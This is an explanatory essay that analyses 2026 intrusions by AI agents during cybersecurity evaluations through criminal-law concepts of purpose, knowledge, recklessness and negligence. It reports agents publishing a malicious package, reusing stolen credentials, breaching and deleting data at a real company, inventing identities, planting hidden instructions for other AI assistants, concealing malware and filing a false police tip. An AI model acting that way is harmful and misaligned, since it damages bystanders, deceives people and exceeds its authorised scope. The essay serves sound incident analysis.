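# Telling targeted, instrumental and accidental harm apart in intrusions by AI agents

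## The question and the incidents of 2026

An AI agent is an AI model that works on a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a command line or a browser. In 2026 several agents broke into, or tried to break into, the computer systems of people and companies that had nothing to do with the agents' tasks. The records of such an intrusion usually show what the agent did, but it is harder to establish what part the harm played in its plan and what it took to be true when it acted. Criminal courts face the same problem with human defendants.

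Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave two different answers to the question about belief within six weeks. Its first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), disclosed on July 30 that Claude models had reached the open internet during security tests and entered the systems of three outside organisations. Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software around a model that gives it instructions and carries out its tool calls, and an alignment failure is a fault in what the model itself tends to do. Anthropic based this judgment on what the models believed. It had told them that they had no internet access, so they took the real systems they came across for parts of a simulation, which Anthropic thought was arguably reasonable.

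On September 9, Anthropic took back much of this in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company explained that it had relied on Claude's written reasoning, which regularly described the real internet as simulated. It now thought it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed", and it blamed the mistake on its wish to disclose quickly. Its staff had since read the transcripts more closely, rerun the models from edited copies of the transcripts, and examined the models' internal activity. They concluded that the models had shown two faults of their own: biased reasoning, meaning that they read evidence selectively in favour of carrying on, and recklessness, meaning that they were ready to keep working at a task even where this could do harm.

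In July, Anthropic had seen no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and in September it still found no goals beyond the assigned exercises. The revision therefore concerned what the agents believed, or had grounds to believe, rather than their goals. It was also a smaller change than it may seem, because Anthropic had already written in July that one model went to lengths that fell short of ideal behaviour, whatever that model believed about its surroundings.

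### The exercises and their records

The Anthropic incidents, and the one that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in August, all began with a capture-the-flag task, a security exercise in which the agent must obtain a hidden piece of data, the flag, from a target system. Anthropic gives the model a fictional scenario, tells it that the flag is on another machine on the network, and lets it choose the method. Because the tester asked the agent to break into a computer, the break-in alone is very little evidence of the agent's intent. Whose computer it was, and what the agent believed about that, matter much more.

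The scope of a task is the set of systems and people the agent has permission to act on. Anthropic did not state a scope in any of the prompts behind its four incidents, or limit where Claude could look for the flag. AISI had not "explicitly told" its agents what they must not do on the internet, according to its technical report, as quoted by Out-Law, the legal news service of the law firm Pinsent Masons. In both settings the agents had to infer the scope from the exercise itself. A bystander is a person or organisation that an agent harms but that was not part of the assigned task. Everyone whose case appears below was a bystander, including the company whose name nearly matched that of a fictional target.

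Most of the evidence comes from transcripts. A transcript is the full record of a run: the instructions, the model's written reasoning, its tool calls and their results. The written reasoning, called the chain of thought, is the text a model produces before it acts or answers. In the Anthropic runs, the models alternated between reasoning and action for 10 to 34 hours of active work, with no human turn in between. Anthropic numbers each stretch of reasoning by the action that follows it, so "action 82" refers to both the action and the reasoning written just before it. Models do not always write down everything that influences their actions. This is the weakness in the July verdict, and it is why a sentence such as "this is a simulation" in a chain of thought is evidence of a belief but not proof.

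A model can process only a limited amount of text at once. When the transcript of a long run exceeds that limit, the harness replaces it with a summary and the model continues from there, a process called compaction. The agent then has access to what it noticed earlier only if the summary includes it. An investigator who finds a warning and then a harmful act a thousand actions later therefore has to check whether the warning was still in the agent's context when it acted.

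### What the word "targeted" leaves open

In its July account, Anthropic wrote that Claude "didn't directly target" one victim, a security company. This is accurate for the start of the incident, since Claude did not know the company existed when it released the code that first affected it. But Claude was acting on that company in particular by the time it took credentials the company's own system had leaked and used them to get further into its infrastructure.

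"Targeted" conflates two questions. The first is whether the agent singled out the bystander or hit whoever was in the way. The second is what purpose, if any, the harm served. Harm is an end if the agent causes it for its own sake, and a means, or instrumental, if the agent uses it as a step towards another goal. If the plan doesn't need the harm, the harm is a side effect. An agent may foresee and accept a side effect, so only unforeseen side effects are accidental.

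Whether an attacker singled out a victim and whether it aimed to cause harm are separate questions. A burglar who picks a particular house because the owner keeps a spare key to the bank has singled the owner out, but wants the bank's money and bears the owner no ill will. Someone who poisons a well out of hatred for mankind intends harm without singling anyone out. When a newspaper reports that an agent "targeted" a software developer, readers may picture malice, but the word would also be accurate if the agent only wanted to get past the developer to a flag.

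The answer matters first because it determines what needs fixing. In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents to a false but understandable belief, and its remedies lay mostly outside the model: better checks on internet access, closer monitoring, and prompts that specify which systems are in scope. It thought such a prompt would probably have kept Claude off the internet altogether. By September it had added tests of the model's own conduct, including a misconfigured capture-the-flag task with no solution within its scope, and was expanding training that rewards the model for accepting that a task is impossible. If the harm had been an end in itself, neither set of measures would have addressed the cause. Sealing the network would contain an agent that aimed to do damage, but it wouldn't change that aim.

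The distinction also matters for notification. Anthropic wrote to the three organisations on July 27, and the two it had reached by the end of the month had not noticed anything. Such victims depend on the investigator to tell them what happened. If the agent used a bystander as a means, its plan shows what it was looking for there and how it used what it found. A bystander whom the agent harmed accidentally may appear in the transcript only as an address, or not at all, so the investigator has to start from the harmful thing the agent released and identify everyone it could have affected.

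The distinction also matters for liability, which The Record, a cybersecurity news outlet, listed with disclosure standards among the questions that the summer's announcements had raised for policymakers. Legal systems commonly treat the same damage differently depending on what the person responsible intended and knew. A model is not a legal person, and a court would examine the fault of its developers and testers. Still, whether the agent's plan used a bystander as a means or only harmed one as a side effect bears on what those people could have foreseen.

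### Anthropic's four incidents

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI models and datasets. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. It began on July 23 and halted all its cybersecurity evaluations that day after finding signs of internet access. By July 24 it had identified three incidents. In August, while assembling material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models and had agreed to investigate, staff found a set of transcripts that the search had missed, containing a fourth incident from January 2026. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first pass flagged, and found nothing else of similar or worse severity.

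The same outside partner, Irregular, built the exercises in which all four incidents occurred. Each time, Anthropic told the model that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left access open. The models had their ordinary safety training but ran without the misuse safeguards that accompany the released versions, which is normal practice when a developer measures what a model can do. The incidents comprised seven runs, four in one incident and one in each of the others. Anthropic found no coordination between agents and no attempt to conceal evidence in any of the runs.

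**Mythos 5 and the software package.** Claude Mythos 5 had to obtain a flag from a fictional company. Around action 30 it used credentials it had found in the exercise and reached the real internet, though it had not been offered a route there. A document in the exercise suggested that someone at the fictional company would install a certain package from PyPI, the public registry that supplies most Python software. Between actions 60 and 69 the model decided to publish a malicious package there and wait for the target to install it. Anthropic is unsure whether the challenge's designers intended a solution like this, but finds it plausible.

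The model soon came close to stopping. At action 81 it remarked that the registry's defences against bots seemed like those of the real internet. At the next action it reasoned that if this were so, publishing the package would be a real attack, "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". According to Anthropic, it then convinced itself that the environment was staged. It did not recognise the authorities that had issued the security certificates it saw, which were in fact genuine, and it took the calendar date of 2026 as proof of staging. It never seriously reconsidered. It spent most of the rest of the run trying to get an account at the registry, which included searching for a phone number and making several failed attempts to find money to pay for one.

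The agent uploaded the package between actions 1,395 and 1,450. PyPI removed it in under an hour, after 15 outside systems had installed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security vendors, who install new packages in isolated environments to check them for malware. That limited the damage, but the agent deserves no credit for it, because anyone could have downloaded the package during that time. One vendor's scanner leaked its credentials. Between actions 1,456 and 1,560, the agent collected credentials and used that vendor's credentials to enter a live database. It was preparing another malicious package when the session timed out at action 1,881.

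The relation between harm and task changed during this run. The plan needed only the fictional target's machine to run the package, and the 15 systems that actually ran it contributed nothing to the plan. Their exposure appears to have been a side effect, but it is less clear that it was accidental, because at action 82 the model had spelled out what publishing the package would amount to on the real internet. Entering the vendor's database with stolen credentials was a deliberate further step, though the flag was still the goal. The transcript also contains two compactions, at about actions 870 and 1,690. The first came between the model's early misgivings and the publication of the package, so when the model published, it was working from a summary of the period in which those misgivings occurred.

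**Opus 4.7 and the company with nearly the same name.** The flag in this exercise was the name of a user of a fictional company's chat application. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the intended target for about 1,800 actions without success. It then looked for anything else that belonged to the fictional company and found a real company with an almost identical name and a web application live on the internet. Within about 50 actions, it had broken in and downloaded all the users' email addresses. It then read user data, deleted a user's account and extracted chat histories, and continued until the company's system stopped responding, around action 1,960.

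Four separate runs of the exercise ended at the same company, so the misidentification was evidently not limited to one run. In one of them, the model found accounts left there by other intruders, and Anthropic suspects those intruders were other AI instances. The agent did not take the company for a simulation. At action 1,863, it counted 433 users, described them as real, and began working out which name was the flag. By Anthropic's July count, the model recognised that the system was real in all four runs, and in two of them it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Recognising that the system was real did not lead it to stop in any of the runs.

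Here the agent did single out the bystander, by name, and the intrusion served the task directly, because the model expected to find the flag among the records it took. But reading a name does not require deleting a user, so the account deletion needs its own explanation, and an investigator who classed the whole intrusion as "instrumental" would miss it. The case also shows that the severity of a harm can differ from the severity of the fault behind it. In July Anthropic called this the most serious impact it had found, with several hundred rows of a live database exposed, but in September the company was most worried about the Mythos 5 run.

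**The research model that stopped.** An internal research model, which Anthropic puts at about the level of Mythos 5, worked on its exercise as intended until the evaluation environment automatically shut down the target machine after 24 hours. The model noticed at action 486 that the machine was gone and went to look for it, which took it onto the public internet. There it ran tests to find out whether the internet was real, which Mythos 5 never did systematically. After deliberating for roughly 50,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), it wrongly decided that it was inside a sealed replica.

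On that basis, the model scanned the network around the target that had disappeared, roughly 9,000 addresses by Anthropic's July account, and assumed the live machines there were other contestants' targets. It tried to break into several and got into one, where it downloaded files and installed a script that would let it control the machine remotely. At action 1,238 it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped the attack. Anthropic's September assessment originally said that the model had penetrated several neighbouring systems, but Anthropic corrected the text the day after it was published.

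The agent chose the bystander's machine because it was near the lost target on the network and might hold the flag. For most of the run, the agent did not know who owned it. This could be called singling out in the thin sense that the agent picked an address and worked on it, but the owner's identity mattered only at the end, when it gave the agent its reason to leave.

The January incident involved an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 (a version saved partway through training). The model accidentally made its own target unreachable by giving it a network address that conflicted with another machine's. It recognized that the task had become impossible and issued the command to abort, but the command failed because Anthropic's harness was misconfigured. The model tried to give up seven more times during the rest of the run.

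In between, it kept working. It first retried permitted ways of reaching the target, then found a way out to the internet and to a third party's machine. It stated that this machine was part of the exercise. It gained administrator rights there, gathered more credentials, changed settings to make the machine easier to enter, and read one individual's personal information. The session ended when the model used up its token allowance. Anthropic is less concerned about this incident than about the others, largely because of the attempts to abort, and has examined the run in less depth.

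Those attempts are evidence that the agent did not want access to the third party for its own sake, since an agent that did would be unlikely to keep asking to leave. They are weaker evidence of care. The model raised the possibility that the machines around it were unrelated to the exercise at only one point in the transcript, and it carried on anyway.

### The AISI incident

AISI is the British government body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. Unlike in Anthropic's incident, the institute had deliberately connected the agents to the internet, which matters for what they might have believed. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published on August 4, testers wanted to measure what the models could do under the conditions a capable human attacker would have. They had also switched off the filters developers use to block dangerous requests. They ran seven models on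 two simulated networks. Of the 122 runs, 43 used Mythos 5 and 35 used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations outside the exercise. UK AISI catalogued 19 such actions between July 25 and 28. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine runs according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. UK AISI stresses that the actions fell into a few connected clusters, and that most arose from one sustained effort by one Mythos 5 agent.

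That agent was trying to obtain a flag from a simulated network. It searched GitHub for terms related to the exercise and found a public project that it appears to have mistaken for part of the task. Willison (2026) reproduces a diagram from AISI's technical report that shows the mistake. The agent then submitted a malicious change to the project's code. To get the change accepted, it researched the maintainers, who decide which changes go in, and invented several identities, one of which posed as an independent reviewer and endorsed the code. It also emailed the maintainers under false names and planted hidden instructions meant for other people's AI coding assistants.

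A member of the public who suspected the code opened it in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly had access to that environment. The person publicly warned that the code was malware. The agent denied this, edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless, and used its second account to post support. According to AISI's summary of its reasoning, it timed this support "so it reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated". The whole sequence took 34.5 hours, according to the diagram that Willison reproduced. A human maintainer rejected the change, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

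None of Anthropic's four transcripts contains anything like this concealment. The concealment shows that the agent could anticipate a reader's suspicion and plan around it. It doesn't show whether the agent thought the reader was a real person, because a player in a simulated exercise with scripted reviewers would have to plan in much the same way. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model called the people it was attacking "personas", a word that suits invented characters. In August, UK AISI could not be certain when the agent understood that its actions had real-world effects, and described its evidence as mixed.

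The maintainers' role in the plan is clearer. The agent picked them out, studied them and wrote to them individually to get approval for a code change that it expected would lead to the flag. UK AISI likewise says that the agent fundamentally acted as it did to complete the task. By contrast, the agent had not sought out the member of the public who ran the malicious code. That person came into contact with the code by investigating it.

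Several things made the task harder than the testers intended, including a mistake in the prompt that, in a number of runs, led the agent to believe wrongly that no solution existed within the intended scope. UK AISI thinks that near-impossible tasks push models towards more transgressive methods, but it does not accept this as a full explanation, because in some runs an agent behaved the same way with all the instructions it needed to solve the task properly. Willison found it entirely unsurprising that the agents attacked real targets, given open internet access and disabled filters. Those conditions explain well how the agents could reach outsiders, but not why AISI found no such action in 112 runs under the same testing arrangements.

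Some agents also reused another agent's work, which makes it harder to tell whose plan it was. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to cooperate with other agents working on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing the accounts and materials it had set up. Later agents found and used these. An investigator who read only a later agent's transcript would see it pick up a ready-made false identity, but not how or why another agent had created it.

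AISI discovered the activity on the morning of July 28, when its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through an anonymity network. Staff stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. Before publishing, the institute contacted GitHub and other affected parties, and worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and inform the users the agents had dealt with. It has also searched about 40,000 older evaluation transcripts for similar behaviour, as iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports.

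### Meta, Google and a false tip to the police

Two other developers, Meta and Google, confirmed intrusions of the same general kind. In August 2026, CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* that a Meta model had entered a real firm's systems. In September, The Indian Express reported in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* that a Google model had broken into three companies' systems. Knowing that an intrusion happened during a test does not establish what the agent was looking for once it was inside.

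In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed further unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In July, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The tip ended up as spam. According to Fortune's October report, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...*, the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the submission "unacceptable".

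## What the law means by purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence

In its September account, Anthropic described its models as reckless and Mythos 5's judgment of its surroundings as negligent. Both words have narrower meanings in criminal law. Anthropic used "reckless" to describe a general tendency in a model. In law, a person is reckless towards a particular risk on a particular occasion, and only if they are aware of that risk. A reader who takes the word in its legal sense may think Anthropic found that each model was aware of the risk it was taking, and there is little evidence of that for Opus 4.7.

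### Four mental states

Lawyers call the mental part of an offence mens rea, Latin for "guilty mind". Section 2.02 of the *Model Penal Code*, a template that the American Law Institute published in 1962 and that many US states have drawn on, distinguishes four mental states.

A person causes a result purposely if causing it is their "conscious object", and knowingly if they are aware that their conduct is practically certain to cause it. They are reckless if they consciously disregard a "substantial and unjustifiable risk", and negligent if they are unaware of such a risk but should be aware of it. In either case, disregarding the risk or failing to see it must be a gross deviation from the conduct or care one could expect of someone in that situation.

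Suppose a builder knocks down a wall and it crushes the neighbour's greenhouse. He acted purposely if he wanted to destroy the greenhouse, and knowingly if he only wanted the wall down but knew it would hit the greenhouse. He was reckless if he saw that it might land there and carried on without good reason, and negligent if he missed the risk because he didn't look over the wall first.

Under the Code, proof of a more serious mental state also satisfies a requirement for a less serious one. An investigator can apply the same rule to a transcript. Even if the investigator can't tell from it whether an agent acted with purpose or knowledge, the transcript may still support a finding of at least recklessness.

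Purpose does not depend on the odds of success. In an example from the answer notes to an Oxford University Press criminal law textbook, a man sets out to kill a woman by a method he thinks unlikely to work. When she dies, he has still intended her death. Purpose can also be conditional. An agent that plans to search a stranger's records only if it can't find the flag elsewhere still has the purpose of searching them, because the condition does not remove the harm.

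A person causes harm purposely whether the harm is his end or a means to it. Someone who smashes a car window to reach a handbag has the conscious object of breaking the glass, even though he wants only the handbag. A finding of purpose therefore doesn't establish whether an agent wanted the harm for its own sake or used it to achieve something else.

### Foresight, wilful blindness and transferred intent

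English law draws the boundary of intention in a different place. In the leading case, the House of Lords' *R v Woollin* (1998), a father had lost his temper and thrown his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, killing him. The prosecution accepted that he had not wanted to injure the child seriously. The trial judge told the jury that it could find intention if the father must have realised that there was a "substantial risk" of serious injury. The Lords thought this blurred the line between intention and recklessness, and they replaced the murder conviction with one for manslaughter. If a defendant did not aim to kill or seriously injure, a jury may find intention only if death or serious injury was virtually certain, barring some unforeseen intervention, and the defendant realised this.

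In English law, a court can find that a person intended a result they foresaw as practically certain, even if it was not their aim. Lawyers call this oblique intent. The Model Penal Code treats the same foresight as knowledge, and uses "intentionally" to mean "purposely". "The agent intended the harm" can therefore be true under the English test and false under the American one, so an investigator who writes it should specify which test applies.

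The test of virtual certainty is hard to meet. The House of Lords accepted that it may exclude a terrorist whose bomb kills a member of the disposal team, since he may not have foreseen that death as virtually certain. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) uses Jeremy Bentham's example of a hunter who shoots at a deer knowing that he is likely to hit King William II. The article argues that designers of AI systems, like the hunter, indirectly intend the likely consequences that they know of and understand. Under the *Woollin* test, foreseeing a consequence as likely is not enough for intention, so most such designers would be reckless at worst.

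The trial judge in *Woollin* also told the jury, correctly, to ask whether the father foresaw the injury "in the second before or at the time of throwing". Timing matters even more for an agent whose memory changes during a run. Mythos 5's misgivings at action 82 came more than 1,300 actions and one compaction before it published its package, so they do not establish what it was aware of when it published.

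Wilful blindness is deliberately avoiding certainty, as when a courier suspects that there are drugs in the suitcase and decides not to look. Under the Code, someone who realises that a fact is highly probable counts as knowing it, unless he sincerely believes the opposite. Courts that use the term "wilful blindness" usually also require that the person deliberately avoided finding out. Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether the internet it had reached was real, which looks like the courier's conduct. But its chain of thought asserted that everything was simulated, so whether the doctrine fits depends on whether that statement expressed a sincere belief, which would fall under the Code's exception, or merely allowed the work to go on.

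Under the doctrine of transferred intent, if someone shoots at one person and hits another, the law transfers the intention to harm the first person to the second. Mythos 5's package also reached unintended targets, since the model meant it for a fictional company and 15 other systems ran it. But the shooter's original intention was criminal, whereas the agent had its tester's permission to attack the fictional company, so there was no wrongful intention to transfer. The doctrine doesn't fit Opus 4.7 either, because that model reached the system it was aiming at but was mistaken about being allowed to access it. Transferred intent is also a rule for assigning blame, and it would misdescribe an agent's plan that didn't include the bystander.

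### One act, several mental states

In element analysis, lawyers divide an offence into conduct, attendant circumstances and, for some offences, a result (such as damage), and ask about the mental state for each element separately. Suppose a man leaves a restaurant with someone else's umbrella, thinking it is his own. He took the umbrella on purpose, which is the conduct, but did not know the circumstance that it belonged to another person. The Code's tests for the four mental states therefore differ slightly between elements. For example, acting purposely towards a circumstance requires only that the person is aware of it, or believes or hopes that it exists.

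In the intrusions of 2026, the conduct was entering systems, which each agent did deliberately, as its task required. The circumstances were that the system belonged to an outsider who had given no permission. The results included a deleted account and exposed data. Knowing that the conduct was deliberate reveals very little about the agent's mental state regarding the circumstances or results. Where the grade of an offence depends on the mental state, the Code grades it by the least serious state established for any material element. Purposeful conduct combined with negligence about permission would therefore count as negligence.

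The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US federal law against hacking, has a similar structure. The official text on govinfo grades damage to computers as follows:

| Starting act | Mental state towards the damage | Maximum prison term, first offence |
|---|---|---|
| Knowingly causing the transmission of a program, code or command | Intentional | 10 years |
| Intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation | Reckless | 5 years |
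| Intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation | None required, if the access causes damage and loss | 1 year |

The ten-year and five-year maximums apply only if the offence causes one of several listed harms, such as losses of at least $5,000 or damage to ten or more computers within a year. Otherwise the maximum is one year. The maximum is higher for intentional damage that leads to serious injury or death.

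"Damage" here means any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. Deleting a user's account clearly qualifies, but copying email addresses probably does not. The same law makes it a separate offence to obtain information through intentional unauthorised access. The 15 systems that installed Mythos 5's package exceed the threshold of ten, but they were apparently isolated environments built to run suspicious code, so it is debatable whether running the package impaired them.

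All three damage offences begin with a knowing or intentional act, and it is hard to say whose act that would be when an agent does the hacking. In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) ask whether a company could be liable under the Act for what its agent did. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) notes that a rogue agent may pursue its assigned goal by methods beyond its authorised scope, without malicious intent. Lack of malice wouldn't help a human intruder, because none of the three offences requires it. The greater obstacle to a prosecution is that testers who believed their network was sealed did not intend to access anyone else's computer. The Act also doesn't allow anyone to sue under it for negligent software design.

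### Two mistakes

The textbook chapter *§ 12.04 Model Penal Code* explains that a mistake about the facts is a defence under the Code if it negates the mental state that the offence requires. A sincere mistake, however foolish, is therefore a defence to a charge that requires knowledge, but the belief must also be reasonable if the charge is negligence. The Code defines a reasonable belief as one that the person is neither reckless nor negligent in holding.

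Mythos 5's mistake, if it was one, was about whether any outsider existed. If its surroundings had been simulated, nobody outside the exercise would have been harmed, so a sincere belief that they were simulated would rule out knowledge of harm. In July Anthropic thought this belief was arguably reasonable. By September its view was, in legal terms, that the model had been at least negligent in forming it. It pointed out that steps in the model's plan, such as searching for cryptocurrency, were unlikely to belong to a security exercise.

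It is harder to decide whether Mythos 5 was also reckless. It named the risk and then argued against it. If it still had doubts when it went ahead, it consciously disregarded a risk. If the argument removed those doubts, it was no longer aware of a risk, and its fault lay in how it lost that awareness. Biased reasoning can remove doubt, and a transcript that records only the conclusion doesn't show whether this happened.

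Anthropic later cut off copies of the transcript at various points during the attack and questioned Opus 4.7. The model correctly answered that the company was real in 89% of replies, and wrongly answered that it had authorisation in 75%. When Anthropic asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model answered every time that it did not.

Someone who wrongly believes they were authorised may be mistaken about a fact, as when a security tester relies on a forged letter of permission, or about what counts as permission, as when a tester takes an unlocked door for an invitation. Under the Code, the second kind of mistake is generally no excuse, because it is ignorance of what the law requires. Opus 4.7 showed signs of both. Its reasoning included the possibility that the organisers had made an arrangement with the company, which is a question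 of fact. But it also treated the site as part of the exercise because the site was reachable and shared the target's name, neither of which amounts to permission.

When asked which of three descriptions fit the system, the model gave an average probability of 47% to a real company that had an arrangement with the organisers, 27% to something built for the exercise, and 25% to a real company with no connection to it. A one-in-four chance of attacking an unconnected company is a substantial risk, and going ahead with that estimate in mind would be reckless. But the model gave the estimate because it was asked. When Anthropic reran key moments without asking, questions about ownership or authorisation appeared in its reasoning in only 1.5% of the reruns. Because the model so rarely raised the question unprompted, its conduct looks more like negligence about permission in the Code's terms, even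 though Anthropic called the attack reckless.

### A grid of aim and awareness

Aim and awareness can vary independently, so a finding should state both. In the grid below, aim is the role a harmful effect played in the agent's plan. Awareness is what the agent believed, when it acted, about whether the effect would fall on a real outsider who had not agreed to it. Each cell describes a fact about an agent that would place a harm in that cell.

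| Aim | Certain | Aware of a risk | Unaware, but should have known | No reason to know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End | It identifies the owner as an outsider and keeps doing damage after it has the flag. | It notes that the system may be an outsider's, then does damage that serves no task. | It wrecks for its own sake what it takes for a dummy, despite clear signs that it is real. | It wrecks for its own sake what every available sign shows to be a dummy. |
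| Means | It records that the data belong to an outsider who gave no permission, and takes them to find the flag. | It doubts that it has permission and uses the system anyway, because the plan needs it. | It uses the system without asking whose it is, though the answer is in its context. | Its tester lists an outsider's address as a target by mistake. |
| Neither | It expects its method to shut down an outsider's service and proceeds. | It notes that strangers may install its code and publishes it. | It publishes code that anyone can install without considering strangers. | A normally harmless command crashes an outsider's system through a hidden fault. |

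Oblique intent belongs in the cell for an expected shutdown. Accidental harm, meaning an unforeseen side effect, covers two cells of the bottom row, and the law excuses only the one where the agent had no reason to know. The top row can apply even when the agent is unaware, because an agent could seek, and perhaps enjoy, destruction in what it believed to be a toy world. A developer would want to know about such a tendency even if nobody had been hurt.

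Mythos 5's 15 unplanned installations belong in the bottom row, and the dispute is over whether the model was aware of a risk or only should have been. Opus 4.7 copied email addresses as a means to an end, and for the reasons above it probably should have known that it had no permission. It is unclear which row its deletion of an account belongs in. When Anthropic questioned the model, it listed the deletion among the things it should not have done, but that does not explain why it deleted the account. Nothing in Anthropic's four incidents clearly belongs in the top row. To put a harm there, an investigator would need evidence that an agent went out of its way to do damage that could not help with its task.

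### Whether the categories need a mind

The Code's definitions use the words "conscious" and "aware" and define an act as a bodily movement, so read literally they cannot apply to an AI agent. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) sets out the traditional position that an agent cannot be responsible for a crime because it lacks legal personhood, intent, capacity or knowledge. A related objection concerns automatism, the law's term for behaviour the accused was not aware of, such as movements during sleep. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) discusses whether automatism might cover agents trained by trial and error without an explicit model of what their actions will lead to. If so, perhaps these agents could not act intentionally. The comparison is weaker for an agent that writes out a plan and revises it when it meets an obstacle.

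Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, accept that AI programs lack human-like intentions and argue that the law can do without them. They worry that if liability depends on intention, a company could escape it by using a machine that has none. They propose two remedies that the law already uses for humans and corporations. The law can presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, or it can apply an objective standard, such as reasonable care, regardless of what the actor had in mind. In both cases, the people and companies that design, train and deploy the program are responsible.

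English law once applied a similar presumption to people. In 1960 the House of Lords ruled that a driver who had killed a policeman was deemed to have foreseen whatever a reasonable person would have foreseen. The ruling drew severe criticism, and Parliament reversed its effect in 1967. Ayres and Balkin argue that such a rule would not be unjust for programs. The best reasons for examining a person's actual state of mind, in their view, are to protect liberty and to avoid frightening people out of innocent or valuable conduct, and a program has no liberty to protect and is not frightened by the threat of liability.

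This is a strong argument about who should pay, but it is still necessary to find out how an agent works. Under the presumption, Mythos 5 would probably count as intending the 15 installations and Opus 4.7 as intending the theft of user data, so the grid would have only one column. That may not matter to a victim seeking compensation, but a developer trying to prevent the next intrusion would lose the information it needs.

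The agent's tendencies also matter to the standard of care, because a company can only take reasonable precautions against what it can foresee. Anthropic had reported milder forms of both faults in earlier models. Claude Mythos Preview, for instance, had searched for users' credentials through low-level access to running programs. Anthropic had also trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with early exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. It released the version without them, which its staff found much more usable, and now thinks removing the exercises was a mistake. Ayres and Balkin would judge such a choice much as courts judge the design of a product, by weighing its risks against its usefulness. To do that, a court would need to know how the exercises change the model.

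Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, dispute the premise that intention requires a human inner life. They argue that legal intent has never described inner states. Courts infer it from conduct, attribute it to corporations, which have no minds, and in contract law often disregard what a party privately thought. In one of their examples, a man claimed he had signed away his farm as a joke, and the court held him to what his words and conduct had reasonably conveyed. They cite Ayres and Balkin as an example of "metaphysical denial". The label is a little unfair, since Ayres and Balkin are willing to ascribe intentions to programs and, like Gervais and Nay, leave responsibility with humans and companies. The two pairs disagree about whether an agent's own behaviour can be evidence of intent or whether the law should simply presume intent.

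Other recent work also treats behaviour as evidence. *Operational Agency* (2026) uses an AI system's goal-directedness as a stand-in for a culpable mental state, and compares it to corporate policy. It suggests that when a broad goal, such as maximising user engagement at all costs, foreseeably leads to harm, the goal may be evidence of recklessness or negligence rather than specific intent. "Get the flag" is a similarly broad goal when nobody has stated its limits. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) proposes a higher standard for manufacturers whose agents cause harm intentionally than for those whose agents cause it negligently or accidentally. Because its method does not model an agent's beliefs, it claims only that an agent "shows evidence of intending something". *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues for designing agents that obey human laws. Many laws depend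 on purpose or knowledge, so checking whether an agent has obeyed them would require a way to apply those terms to it.

The four categories can be read as claims about how an agent's behaviour depends on information. An agent pursues harm purposely if it adjusts its actions to bring the harm about, for example by finding another route if the first is blocked. It knows a fact if it can use that fact in its plans and answers. It is reckless if it has taken in information about an unjustified risk and carries on regardless. It is negligent if the information was available and the agent was able to understand it, but the risk never entered its reasoning. An investigator can test claims like these without deciding whether the agent is conscious.

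Anthropic's experiments fit this reading and separate the two mistakes. More evidence that the company was real did not change what Opus 4.7 did, but clear signs that the model lacked permission largely stopped the attack, so its belief about permission was shaping its conduct. More evidence that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but the model stopped only when that evidence was unambiguous. Its belief that it was in a simulation seems to have affected its conduct less than its chain of thought suggests.

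The agents in these incidents combined many kinds of evidence, invented new methods when old ones failed and answered questions about what they were doing. A thermostat would also pass the test of depending on information, but it has only one response to one measurement, so the categories have much less to describe. Describing an agent with these categories doesn't settle whether to blame it. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* points out that punishing a whole model would also punish its "innocent" instances, the copies that did nothing wrong. Researchers at Anthropic have also sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

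## Testing whether a harm was an end, a means or a side effect

In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), the philosopher Michael Bratman compares two bomber pilots in the same war. Terror Bomber attacks a school to kill the children, because he expects their deaths to terrorise the enemy's population and weaken its war effort. Strategic Bomber attacks a munitions plant, knowing that he will also destroy the school next door and kill the children inside. He has worried about this a good deal and decided that the military gain outweighs it. Bratman calls the deaths an intended means for Terror Bomber and only an expected side effect for Strategic Bomber. Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* reproduces the passage.

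Both pilots foresee the deaths, so an investigator could not tell them apart by finding out what they knew. They are in the same awareness column of the grid of aim and awareness, but in different rows because their aims differ.

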